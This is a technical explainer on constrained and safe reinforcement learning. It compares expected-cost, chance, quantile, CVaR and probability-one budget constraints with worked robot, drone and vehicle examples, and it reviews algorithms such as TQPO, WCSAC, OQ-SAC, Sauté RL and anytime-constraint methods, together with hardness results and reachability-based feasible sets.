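Boole's inequality holds whether or not the steps are independent:

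P(any violation) ≤ Σ P(violation at step t) = E[number of violations]

Wachi and colleagues use it to show that limiting the expected number of violations to δ also keeps the chance of any violation at or below δ. Designers can therefore enforce a joint chance constraint with algorithms for expected costs. They can also divide δ among the steps, which *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) describes as the historical approach. If δ is 5% and the task has 1,000 steps, an equal division limits the chance of a violation at each step to 0.005%. In a task that never ends, the per-step limits must still add up to δ, so they must shrink towards zero. The paper calls solving that case without conservative approximations an open challenge.

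The count must be undiscounted, because a discounted limit can permit a late collision in every episode.

By Boole's inequality, a limit on the expected number of violations per episode also limits the chance of any violation, but the converse is false. If a robot gets stuck against a wall for 40 steps in 5% of its episodes, and each of those steps is a violation, it meets a 5% limit on the chance of any violation. But it averages two violations per episode, 40 times the 0.05 that the expected-count limit allows.

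This strictness can reduce reward. The robot in the earlier example makes ten crossings per episode, each by a corridor (reward 10, violation probability 0.2) or a safe detour (reward 6). If the expected number of violations per episode must be at most 0.2, the robot can take the corridor once and earns 64. Under a joint chance constraint of 0.2, it can take the corridor at the first crossing and then the detour for the rest of the episode, unless the first crossing causes a violation. In that case the episode has already failed, so the robot takes the corridor nine more times. On average, it earns 71.2 and causes 0.56 violations per episode.

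Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, bound the reward lost by limiting the expected number of violations instead of the probability of any violation. In the example, a policy with a 0.2 chance of any violation averages at most 2 violations in ten crossings, which is 1.8 more than the expected-count limit allows. Allowing one more expected violation adds at most 20 units of reward, so the loss is at most 36 units, compared with an actual loss of 7.2. The bound shrinks as δ approaches zero, but Chen and colleagues caution that the reward gained per additional expected violation also depends on δ.

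### Giving up after the first violation

The robot's behaviour after a violation is a known side effect of joint chance constraints. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) describes controllers that actively cause violations because they can finish an episode at little cost once it has failed. Cost here means the quantity the controller should minimise, such as effort, not harm. In the paper's simplest test, the standard controller's cost averaged 0.96 on unsafe runs and 16.38 on safe ones.

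To remedy this, the paper optimises performance only over the runs that stay safe, so the controller gains nothing from failing. The average cost of unsafe runs rose to 6.85, while the average for safe runs hardly changed, at 16.23.

A joint chance constraint also complicates the policy because the robot has to remember whether it has already had a violation, as it does under a probability-one budget. With a limit of 0.1, it would also have to choose at random at the first crossing. The linear program for expected costs therefore cannot express such a limit using the original states alone.

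### Quantiles and the mean of the worst episodes

The 95% quantile of cost is the smallest number that at least 95% of episodes do not exceed. Keeping this quantile at or below d is the same as keeping the chance of a cost above d to at most 5%. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) uses this equivalence to turn the limit on probability into a limit on the quantile, which an algorithm can compare with d and penalise.

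Suppose a policy incurs a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its mean cost is 1 and its 95% quantile is 0. The quantile would still be 0 if the cost in the rare episodes were a million, because it depends on how many episodes exceed a level, not by how much.

CVaR does respond to the size of the rare cost. Among 100 typical episodes, the worst five cost 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the CVaR for the worst 5% is 20. In general, it averages the quantiles q_u over the worst share:

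CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ q_u(C) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

At α = 1, conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the ordinary mean. In the example, it rises from 1 to 10 at α = 0.1, to 20 at α = 0.05 and to 100 at α = 0.01. It stays at 100 for smaller α because that is the worst possible cost. A designer can therefore lower α to move from an expected-cost limit towards a probability-one budget.

For costs that are never negative, two inequalities connect these measures:

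E[C] ≤ CVaR_α(C) ≤ E[C]/α and q_{1−α}(C) ≤ CVaR_α(C)

A CVaR limit is at least as strict as the quantile limit with the same d and the same share of episodes. A low enough limit on the mean also limits the CVaR. If the mean is at most 2.5, the worst tenth of episodes cannot average more than 25.

Jung and colleagues suggest that an insurer would want CVaR, because premiums depend on the size of the losses, whereas a company developing self-driving cars needs the quantile to guarantee a limit on the probability of an accident. The choice is less clear if accidents differ in severity, because a quantile limit treats a scratch and a fatal crash the same if both exceed d.

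The name CVaR is not always used consistently. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, uses it for a limit on the expected excess over the budget, E[max(C − d, 0)]. With d = 20, the example policy has an expected excess of 0.8, while the mean cost of its worst 5% is 20.

### Why tails need more episodes

An estimate of CVaR uses only the worst episodes in a sample. With 100 episodes, an estimate for the worst tenth uses ten of them, but an estimate for the worst hundredth uses only one. Using ten episodes to estimate the worst thousandth requires a sample of 10,000.

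CVaR estimates from small samples are unreliable, as the example policy shows. There is a 37% chance that none of 100 test episodes has a cost of 100, in which case the estimated CVaR is 0. If one episode does, the estimate for the worst 5% is 20, and if two do, it is 40. The estimate has a standard deviation of about 20, compared with about 1 for the estimated mean.

Training has the same problem, because an algorithm has to estimate how each change to the policy would affect the tail. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) notes that methods which estimate this directly often need heavy computation or many episodes. Its method trains a network to predict the distribution of future returns and computes CVaR from the prediction. This requires fewer samples, but any error in the predicted tail becomes an error in the safety estimate.

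Chance limits also take many episodes to check when a policy's violation rate is close to the limit. Distinguishing a rate of 4% from a limit of 5% with reasonable confidence takes about 1,300 episodes. Distinguishing 4.9% from 5% takes about 130,000, because a margin ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many episodes.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) proves a similar result for learning in finite problems. The learner must find a safe policy that earns nearly as much as the best policy whose violation probability stays ρ below the limit. The number of samples needed for safety grows as 1/ρ², and no learner can improve on that rate by more than logarithmic factors.

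Lu and Yi's algorithm calculates a policy's probability of exceeding the budget for each combination of state, remaining budget and time step. It rounds costs up and the budget down, and uses pessimistic estimates of the transition probabilities, so that errors make a policy look less safe than it is. It can reuse the same samples to check every candidate policy. The proof assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state and that some planner can find the best policy that passes the check. Lu and Yi do not claim that such a planner would be fast.

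### Training under a quantile limit

Tilted Quantile Policy Optimization (TQPO), from Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, adapts PPO-Lagrangian to a quantile. For a 95% target, it repeats these steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes and find the cost that 95% of them do not exceed. Move a running estimate q part of the way towards it.
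2. Update the policy with PPO, subtracting a penalty λ for outcomes whose total cost is above q. This makes the behaviour that led to them less likely.
3. Update λ as in the ordinary Lagrangian method, but in proportion to q − d.

The "tilt" corrects an imbalance in the third step. With a limit of 15, an early policy with a quantile of 60 raises λ by 45 units, while even a policy with a quantile of 0 lowers it by only 15. The penalty therefore overshoots quickly and comes down slowly. TQPO weights increases and decreases according to how often recent quantiles have been below the limit. With a weight of 0.1 on increases and 0.9 on decreases, the same policies would raise λ by 4.5 and lower it by 13.5.

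The tests used three tasks in which a robot has to reach goals without touching obstacles. PPO-Lagrangian kept the average cost near the limit of 15, but fewer than 70% of its episodes stayed within that limit. TQPO, set to keep 95% of episodes within the limit, kept 95%, 94% and 93% as the tasks got harder.

QCPO, the earlier algorithm from Jung and colleagues, fits a Weibull curve to the tail of the cost distribution instead of using sampled quantiles directly. It kept 97%, 97% and 94% of episodes within the limit but earned much less reward than TQPO. QCPO earned 2.1 against TQPO's 14.2 on the easiest task, and 3.5 against 12.5 on the next. Without the tilt, TQPO earned 10.3 and 5.3 on these tasks, which suggests that better control of λ accounts for much of the improvement. Li, Ruan and Geng also prove that TQPO converges to the best policy, but they assume a strictly concave penalised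 objective, which neural networks do not generally have.

### Training under a CVaR limit

Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) trains a critic to predict the mean Q_c and variance V_c of the remaining cost for each state and action. It then treats the cost as normally distributed, which gives a simple formula:

CVaR_α = Q_c + √V_c · φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution function. At α = 0.1, the factor multiplying the standard deviation is about 1.75, so a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8 give a CVaR of 24. In *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, the policy maximises predicted reward minus a weight times this CVaR. The algorithm adjusts the weight like a Lagrange multiplier, using the estimated CVaR in place of the expected cost.

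The normal curve can badly underestimate rare costs. For the policy that costs 100 in 1% of episodes, the formula gives 21.5 for the worst 5%, close to the true 20. For the worst 1%, it gives 27.5, but the true value is 100. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) identifies another weakness. WCSAC adjusts the penalty weight using the critic's own estimate, so the penalty stays too low if the critic underestimates the tail.

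In theory, a policy that meets WCSAC's CVaR limit should also meet the corresponding chance limit. When Jung and colleagues tested WCSAC with targets of 10% and 20%, it met them on the easiest of their three tasks but not on the other two.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested OQ-SAC, a method that does not assume costs are normally distributed. Each of its three cost critics predicts 16 quantiles of the remaining cost, and the policy's penalty uses the average of the highest four. The method samples costly steps more often than others during training, so the critics train on more of the rare events. While collecting data, the agent also shifts its actions towards ones that might combine high reward with low cost. The penalty weight is a fixed number chosen for each task, so the method discourages tail costs without enforcing a particular limit during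 training.

After training, each policy was tested on 100 episodes to check whether the worst tenth had an average cost of at most 25. The first four tasks below have a speed limit, and the others require navigation around hazards.

| Task | OQ-SAC: return | OQ-SAC: mean cost | OQ-SAC: worst 10% | SAC-Lagrangian: worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 0 | 597 |
| Hopper | 2,877 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 97 |
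| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 58 | 358 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 99 | 397 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 88 | 468 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 20 | 204 | 76 |

OQ-SAC kept the tail within 25 in every training run on three of the speed tasks and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The CVaR penalty may not be the reason, since a version that penalised the mean of all 16 quantiles was also safe in every run on HalfCheetah and Hopper, the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tested it. Ordinary Lagrangian methods with lower limits on mean cost also produced safe policies, though with only one run each.

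No method controlled the tail of the cost distribution on the navigation tasks. On PointPush1, OQ-SAC's mean cost of 20 was below the usual limit of 25, but the worst tenth of its costs averaged 204. Tetteh and Fleming also tried four kinds of stronger constraint on the easier PointGoal1 task, including penalties based on CVaR. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, while the average of the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

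Their explanation is that tail control works only when episodes that are both safe and rewarding are common. On HalfCheetah, every OQ-SAC episode they examined was within the limit, and the median return was 2,931. On PointButton1, some safe episodes also had high returns, but only 7% of episodes were safe. This evidence is correlational and does not separate the effect of rare safe episodes from other differences between speed and navigation tasks. They also varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1, with one training run per setting. The worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of 41 with one hazard and 397 with sixteen, so the average exceeded the limit even with one hazard.

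## Can a budget for a whole episode be turned into a per-step limit?

An episode budget can be turned into a per-step limit if the agent tracks how much of the budget is left. If a robot may cause at most three violations per episode, the equivalent per-step rule is that no step may cost more than the remaining budget, which starts at 3 and falls by 1 with each violation. The conversion is exact when the budget must hold with probability one. Computing the best policy is then easy if the cost just counts violations, but it can be extremely hard if costs take arbitrary values.

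### Tracking the remaining budget

Let d be the budget for the episode and η_t the amount left before step t. The agent starts with η_0 = d and updates it after every step:

η_{t+1} = (η_t − c_t) / γ

The per-step limit is then c_t ≤ η_t, where η_t is the remaining budget. Dividing the remaining budget by γ accounts for the lower weight of later costs. With γ = 0.9 and a total budget of d = 1, a cost of 0.55 at step 0 leaves 0.45. This becomes 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 at step 1, because a cost of 0.5 at that step adds 0.45 to the discounted total.

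The proof is short. Applying the update repeatedly gives

η_{t+1} = (d − (c_0 + γc_1 + ... + γ^t c_t)) / γ^{t+1}

so η_{t+1} is at least zero exactly when the discounted cost up to step t is within d. The update rule also makes η_{t+1} at least zero exactly when c_t ≤ η_t. Since costs are never negative, the running total never falls, and it ends within d exactly when it was within d after every step. An episode therefore stays within its budget if and only if c_t ≤ η_t at every step.

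Wachi and colleagues use this result to show that the probability-one budget (formulation 5 in their list) is a special case of a per-step limit that changes over time (formulation 7). This limit depends on the costs so far, so it can differ at the same step of two episodes. The agent has to treat η_t as part of the state, a technique called state augmentation.

If an action's cost is random, the agent may take the action only if its highest possible cost is at most η_t. In the earlier example with ten crossings and a budget of 1, the robot may use the corridor until its first violation and must take the detour after that. Ordinary dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, gives the value of this plan. Let W_n be the extra reward, compared with always taking the detour, when n crossings remain and the budget is unspent. Each corridor crossing adds 4 and has a 0.8 probability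 of leaving the budget unspent, so W_n = 4 + 0.8W_{n−1}. Starting from W_0 = 0, this gives W_10 = 17.9 and a total reward of 77.9.

The conversion keeps the weakness of discounted limits. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.1, the remaining budget grows as long as the robot causes no violations. At step 230 the budget passes 1, so the robot is allowed to cause a violation. Once the budget passes 100, dividing by γ adds back at least as much as each violation uses up, which is why the robot in the earlier example could violate the constraint at every late step.

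When costs can be negative, an episode can end within budget even if its running total exceeded the budget along the way. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use negative costs to represent refuelling. If a car with a 50-litre tank needs 60 litres to reach a filling station and takes on 40 litres there, its final total is 20, which is within the budget of 50, but it ran out of fuel on the way. McMahan and Zhu therefore require the running total to stay within budget after every step with probability one, which they call an anytime constraint. When costs are never negative, this is equivalent to requiring the final total to be within budget with probability one.

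### The catch for expected costs

Wachi and colleagues also apply the conversion to the expected-cost limit. Taking expectations of both sides gives a limit at each step, E[c_t] ≤ E[η_t]. This resembles their formulation 4, which also limits the expected cost at each step. But the designer chooses the limits in formulation 4 in advance, whereas E[η_t] depends on the policy.

In the ten-crossing example with an expected total cost of at most 1, two of the best policies have different limits:

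| Policy | E[η_t] before each crossing |
|---|---|
| Corridor at the first five crossings | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, then 0 |
| Coin toss at every crossing | 1, 0.9, 0.8, and so on down to 0.1 |

Suppose the designer used the second list as fixed limits. Always taking the corridor has an expected cost of 0.2 per crossing, which is within the limit at each of the first nine crossings. The robot could take the corridor at all nine, then take it with probability 0.5 at the tenth, for an expected total cost of 1.9. That is nearly twice what the designer intended, because fixed limits do not fall when the robot incurs more cost.

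The remaining budget η_t also depends on what the agent has done, but the agent can calculate it from its own costs, using the same rule for every policy. E[η_t] is an average over all the episodes a policy could produce, so the agent cannot calculate it from the current episode alone. The conversion holds for each policy, but it does not give the designer a list of numbers to enforce.

### What memory is worth

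Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, use a very small problem to show why the agent needs to track the cost it has incurred. The agent repeatedly goes left or right. Left gives a reward of 1, incurs a cost of 1 and returns the agent to the same state. Right gives no reward and ends the episode. With a budget of 3, an agent that tracks its cost goes left three times and then right.

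An agent without memory cannot do this, because it is in the same state every time it chooses. It has to go left with the same probability p each time, so it makes p/(1 − p) left moves per episode on average. To meet an average limit of 3, it sets p = 0.75.

| Policy | Average reward | Episodes with a cost above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Left three times, then right | 3 | None |
| Left with probability 0.75 each time | 3 | 32% |
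| Always right | 0 | None |

The 32% is the probability of four left moves in a row, 0.75⁴. Another quarter of the episodes end immediately with no reward. Any p above zero leaves some chance of exceeding the budget, so a memoryless policy must always go right to guarantee that it stays within the budget.

Memory removes the overruns here without reducing the average reward. In the ten-crossing example, however, the budget reduced the reward from 80 to 77.9, because the robot could not choose when violations happened. About 11% of its episodes ended with the budget unused. Each unit of expected cost corresponds to 20 units of reward in that example, so the unused budget accounts for the whole loss.

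Castellano and colleagues simulated the left-right problem with a budget of 5. The policy with memory had a total cost of exactly 5 in every episode, while the cost of the policies that met an average limit varied widely. In a second version, going left caused damage only 60% of the time. The policy with memory then went left until it had used up its budget, so it earned at least 5 in every episode. Its average reward works out to 8.3, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The memoryless policy with an average limit of 5 also averages 8.3, but with a standard deviation of 8.8.

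McMahan and Zhu construct a problem where tightening the average limit keeps every episode within budget only by eliminating all reward. Suppose the budget is 10, and the first step costs 10 in half of all episodes and nothing in the rest, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can earn a reward of 100 at a cost of 10. An agent with memory accepts only if the first step cost nothing, so it stays within budget and earns 50 on average. Under an average limit of 10, a memoryless agent accepts half the time. It also earns 50 on average, but its total cost is 20 in a quarter of its episodes. The only average limit that prevents this is 5, and under that limit the memoryless agent never accepts and earns nothing.

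When costs are 0 or 1, the extra memory is modest. A budget of 3 needs four copies of each state, one for each possible remaining budget. Castellano and colleagues prove that a policy based on the current state and the remaining budget can do as well as any policy that remembers the full history. Their proof counts a violation in the enlarged problem only when damage occurs with no budget remaining. The expected number of these violations must be exactly zero, and existing theory shows that a policy under a limit of that form needs only the enlarged problem's current state, which includes the remaining budget.

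### How much budget each action needs

An action can be within the remaining budget now and still lead to a state where the agent has to exceed it. Castellano and colleagues therefore calculate the minimal budget k*(s, a), which is the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and be certain of never overspending, provided that it acts carefully afterwards. It satisfies this recursion:

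k*(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′)]

D(s, a, s′) is 1 if the move can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. The recursion takes the maximum over next states because the budget has to be enough wherever the agent ends up, and the minimum over actions because the agent can then choose the safest action.

Suppose a robot can leave a loading dock through an aisle or down an icy ramp. The aisle damages the robot's load in half of all trips. The ramp causes no damage, but once in a thousand trips the robot slides into a pit, and it needs two climbs to get out, each of which damages the load. The algorithm sets every minimal budget to zero and then applies the recursion until nothing changes:

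| Round | Aisle | Ramp | First climb | Second climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A robot with a budget of 1 must take the aisle, even though the aisle causes 0.5 units of damage on average and the ramp causes only 0.002. The recursion depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on their probabilities. This is correct for a guarantee with probability one, but it is a poor way to reduce total damage.

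Starting from zero matters because the recursion has several solutions. For instance, in a problem that never reaches a damage-free end, adding 1 to every minimal budget gives another solution. Castellano and colleagues prove that the algorithm finds the correct minimal budgets when it starts from zero. A policy stays within its budget if and only if it never takes an action whose minimal budget exceeds the remaining budget. Ruling out those actions leaves fewer states and actions to search when looking for a policy with high reward.

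Because probabilities do not matter, the agent can learn the minimal budgets from relatively little data. It only has to observe every possible outcome once. If each possible outcome has a probability of at least μ, the following number of samples for each state and action is enough to find them all with probability 1 − δ:

N ≥ (1/μ) ln(2|S|²|A| / δ)

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, N is about 1,430, or roughly 570,000 samples in total. The number does not depend on the discount factor. By contrast, the number of samples for learning a nearly optimal policy in an ordinary problem grows with 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million at γ = 0.99.

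Two assumptions limit this result. The learner must be able to sample any action in any state, including the damaging ones, which usually requires a simulator. It also needs a lower bound on the probability of rare outcomes. If the designer assumes μ = 0.01 for the icy ramp, 1,430 samples have about a 24% chance of containing no slide into the pit. The algorithm would then set the ramp's minimal budget to 0, and the robot would use the ramp even with no budget left.

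Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada had already studied the case of a zero budget in *Assured RL* (2020). Their algorithm permanently marks a state-action pair as unsafe once it causes damage or leads to a state whose actions are all marked. It runs alongside standard learning algorithms such as Q-learning, which then avoid the marked actions. The agent can still experience damage while it discovers which actions to avoid.

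### A version for neural networks

A robot with continuous states and costs cannot store a minimal budget for every state and action. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) instead gives the remaining budget to a neural network as an extra input, and the network learns how to use it. The name comes from "safety augmented".

The method changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm alone. A small program around the simulator does three things at each step:

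1. It updates the remaining budget with the same formula as above.
2. It adds the remaining budget to the agent's observation.
3. It replaces the reward with a fixed penalty of −n whenever the remaining budget is negative.

Sootla and colleagues' method can be used with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested it with PPO, TRPO, Soft Actor-Critic and two algorithms that learn a model of the environment. The method has no Lagrange multiplier to adjust during training. The earlier "State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning" added the multiplier itself to the state. Sootla and colleagues instead add the remaining budget, which they argue is a more intuitive measure of how close the agent is to breaking its limit.

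In theory the penalty should be infinite, so that no reward could make up for exceeding the budget. Learning algorithms cannot work with infinite values, so the designer picks a large finite penalty n. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable values converge to those of the infinite-penalty problem as n grows. They assume bounded costs and rewards, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transitions that change continuously with the state and action. They don't show how large n has to be in a particular task.

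Choosing a penalty is therefore still difficult when the budget is added to the state. As with the fixed penalties and survival bonuses described earlier, n has to be very large when violations are rare. The augmented state does let the agent respond to the penalty by taking risks while it has budget left and stopping when it has none.

Because the budget is an input, one policy can work with several budgets. Sootla and colleagues found that a policy trained with one budget could work with others. They also proposed drawing a random budget for each training episode, so that the policy learns to handle a range of them. An operator could then lower the budget after training without retraining the policy. With an ordinary Lagrangian method, the network does not observe the limit, so a new limit requires more training.

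Sootla and colleagues report that their versions of standard algorithms can outperform the best existing methods when satisfying the constraint is especially important. In their simulated-car comparison, described earlier, the worst episodes under CPO and the Lagrangian methods had costs several times the mean. Those methods are designed to control the mean cost, so a method that penalises every episode over budget has an advantage when the goal is to keep each episode within its budget.

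The finite penalty and the neural network do not guarantee that the trained policy will stay within the budget with probability one, and Sootla and colleagues claim only that the method brings that goal closer. The method also doesn't block any action during training, so the agent learns about the penalty by exceeding the budget. Wachi and colleagues therefore list it among the methods that are safe after convergence. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends the approach to tasks that never end and have no discount factor.

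### When the best policy is hard to compute

The examples so far have small whole-number costs, so the remaining budget takes only a few values. With arbitrary costs, the conversion can produce an enormous number of states. Consider a drone that has 10 units of charge for each mission and receives three job offers, one after another:

| Job | Reward | Charge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 6 |
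| Shop | 7 | 5 |
| Office | 7 | 5 |

The hospital has the highest reward per unit of charge, but accepting it leaves too little charge for either of the others. The best plan in which the drone never runs out of charge is to accept the shop and the office, for a reward of 14.

If the 10-unit limit applied only to the average charge, the best plan would be easy to find. The drone would accept jobs in order of reward per unit of charge, accepting the last one with whatever probability brought the average to exactly 10. It would always accept the hospital job and accept the shop job with probability 0.8, earning 15.6 on average. But it would need 11 units of charge in 80% of its missions.

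The knapsack problem is to choose items with different values and weights to maximize total value within a fixed capacity. McMahan and Zhu show that any knapsack problem can be written as a decision problem with an anytime constraint, in which the agent takes or skips one item at each time step. Finding the best policy is therefore NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for it would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. This is true even with one state, two actions, whole-number costs and rewards, and no randomness.

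An agent under an anytime constraint gains nothing by randomising. Whenever a policy chooses at random between several actions, McMahan and Zhu replace the random choice with whichever of those actions leads to the highest reward. The new policy earns at least as much, and its worst-case cost is no higher because the old policy could have made the same choices. Some deterministic policy with memory is therefore always optimal, whereas an optimal policy under an expected-cost limit may need to randomise.

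The coin toss also makes expected-cost limits easy to solve, because a linear program can efficiently find the best randomized policy. But *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) notes that finding the best deterministic policy under an expected-cost limit is also NP-hard. In the drone example, a deterministic plan uses the same charge on every mission, so its average and worst case are equal, and the drone faces the same knapsack problem under either limit.

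To solve the problem exactly, McMahan and Zhu track the running total of costs, which gives the same information as the remaining budget. The computation grows in proportion to the number of different totals that can occur. If each step costs 0 or 1, a 50-step episode has at most 51 totals. If every step has its own arbitrary cost, the number can double at each step and reach 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. In their experiments with random costs, the exact method already took around a minute for episodes of 15 steps. The problem becomes manageable if each cost can be written in a few digits, because many sequences of actions then have the same total.

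### Why small changes to the budget matter

Under an expected-cost limit, a slightly tighter limit reduces the best reward only slightly. Under a budget that holds in every episode, the reward can drop suddenly. The ten-crossing example gives these best rewards:

| Limit d | Total cost at most d on average | Total cost at most d in every episode |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 0.99 | 79.8 | 60 |
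| 1 | 80 | 77.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 90.3 |
| 3 | 100 | 96.8 |

A budget of 0.99 allows no violations, so the robot has to take the detour every time. McMahan and Zhu prove that the best reward is in general a discontinuous function of both the budget and the costs. A small error in measuring either can therefore change the best policy completely.

The jumps also rule out the Lagrangian methods for expected-cost limits, because those methods rely on the best reward being a concave function of the limit, and a function that jumps between flat stretches is not concave. A penalty per unit of cost gives the agent the same incentive to save the last unit of budget as the first.

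### Two budgets at once

A designer with one budget can easily find a policy that stays within it, if one exists, by ignoring reward and working backwards from the end of the episode to find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. McMahan and Zhu prove that finding a policy that stays within two budgets is NP-hard, even if reward is ignored.

Suppose a robot loads packages weighing 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 units, in that order, onto two trucks that can each carry 15. The packages weigh 30 in total, so the robot must fill both trucks. If it always chooses the emptier truck, the first four packages put 13 on each, and the last package does not fit. All five fit only if the 8 and 7 go on one truck and the rest go on the other. Dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums is another standard hard problem, called Partition. McMahan and Zhu turn it into a decision problem in the same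 way, with one budget for each group.

This hardness result also applies to approximate solutions. Even an algorithm that guarantees only 1% of the best reward must find a policy that respects both budgets. If rewards are zero until the final step, earning any reward within both budgets is as hard as solving Partition. Having several expected-cost limits doesn't cause this difficulty, because each one adds only one constraint to the linear program.

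### Accepting a small overrun or a little less reward

The hardness results apply to the worst case and an exact budget. McMahan and Zhu avoid them by rounding costs down, which reduces the number of possible totals. With 50 steps, a budget of 10 and a permitted overrun of 10%, their method rounds each cost down to a multiple of 0.02. The rounding error is at most 0.02 per step, so over the episode it is at most 1, which is the permitted overrun. If costs are never negative, the agent needs to distinguish only 501 totals, instead of up to 2⁵⁰.

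The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that respects the budget exactly, and its cost never exceeds 11. The method is efficient as long as the largest single cost isn't far greater than the budget. This is not a serious restriction when costs are never negative, because the agent can then never take an action that costs more than the whole budget.

If no overrun is acceptable, the designer can run the same method with a budget of 10/1.1, or about 9.09. Even with an overrun, the cost then stays within the original 10. The reward guarantee becomes weaker, because the policy only has to match the best policy for the smaller budget. In the ten-crossing example, reducing the budget from 1 to 0.91 would lower the reward from 77.9 to 60.

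McMahan and Zhu tested the strict version and the version that allows an overrun on random knapsack problems with up to 50 steps, running ten trials for each length. The two versions earned similar rewards even in the worst trial. The best possible reward lies between theirs, so the strict policies were close to optimal. The sudden drops in reward that are possible in theory did not appear in these problems. In a separate test with 100 steps, the method took about 2 seconds. That test measured only speed, because the budget was 100 and each step cost at most 1, so no policy could exceed the budget.

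For a single budget, McMahan later removed the need for this compromise, answering a question the earlier paper had left open. His algorithm finds a policy that never exceeds the budget and earns almost the best possible reward, and its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the required accuracy.

The main idea is to swap the roles of reward and cost. The agent tracks how much reward it still has to collect, rather than how much of the budget is left, and looks for the way to collect it that uses the least budget. In the drone example, a reward of at least 14 needs 10 units of charge and a reward of at least 15 needs 11, so the highest reward possible with 10 units is 14. If an action can lead to several states, the agent sets a reward target for each one so that their probability-weighted average is high enough. Rounding the targets keeps their number small,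 and the rounding errors reduce the reward slightly without breaking the budget.

McMahan's method covers probability-one budgets, anytime constraints and expected-cost limits with deterministic policies. It does not cover chance constraints or several budgets at once, because earlier proofs rule out efficient approximations for those. A designer with two budgets can still use the method that permits a small overrun, but computation rises steeply because, with 501 possible totals for each budget, the agent has to distinguish about 251,000 combinations.

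## How does an algorithm find the states that can be kept safe?

An algorithm can work backwards from violations to find the states that can be kept safe. A state cannot be kept safe if it breaks the rule now, or if every action leads to another state that cannot be kept safe. The remaining states form the feasible set. In a small problem with known dynamics, this calculation gives an exact answer. For a drone or an aircraft, a neural network has to estimate the answer from experience, and errors in the estimate can lead to violations.

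### Braking in time

Suppose a vehicle is d metres from a wall and moves towards it at v metres per step. At each step the vehicle can keep v the same or lower it by 1, and then it moves forward by the new v. The constraint function is h = −d, so the vehicle may touch the wall at d = 0 but not go past it.

If it brakes at every step, it travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + ... + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 metres before it stops. It can therefore stop in time exactly when d ≥ v(v − 1)/2. It needs 3 metres at a speed of 3 and 45 metres at a speed of 10.

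At d = 2 and v = 3, the vehicle has not broken any rule, but the state is unrecoverable. Even if the vehicle brakes, it moves 2 metres and reaches the wall at a speed of 2. At the next step it can slow only to 1, so it crashes. Checking only the current step, or even one step ahead, would not reveal the problem. The vehicle had to act earlier, for example at d = 5 and v = 3, where braking still allows a safe stop but keeping the same speed leads to the unrecoverable state.

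*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example of a fast vehicle close to an obstacle. It distinguishes the safe set, where h ≤ 0 now, from the feasible set, where some policy can keep h ≤ 0 forever.

### The worst violation ahead

The safety value V(s) is the highest value of h from now on if the agent does its best to keep it low. With deterministic dynamics, it satisfies this equation:

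V(s) = max{h(s), min_a V(s′)}

Here s′ is the state that follows action a. We take the minimum over actions because the agent can choose the safest one, and the maximum so that V(s) reflects the worst moment of the future. The feasible set consists of all states with V(s) ≤ 0.

To solve the equation for the vehicle, an algorithm can start with V = h and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. A crash is permanent and has h = 1.

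| Round | d = 4, v = 3 | d = 2, v = 3 | d = 0, v = 2 | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −4 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After two rounds, the value of the unrecoverable state has risen to 1. The state in which the vehicle starts 4 metres away has a value of −1, because the vehicle can stop with 1 metre to spare.

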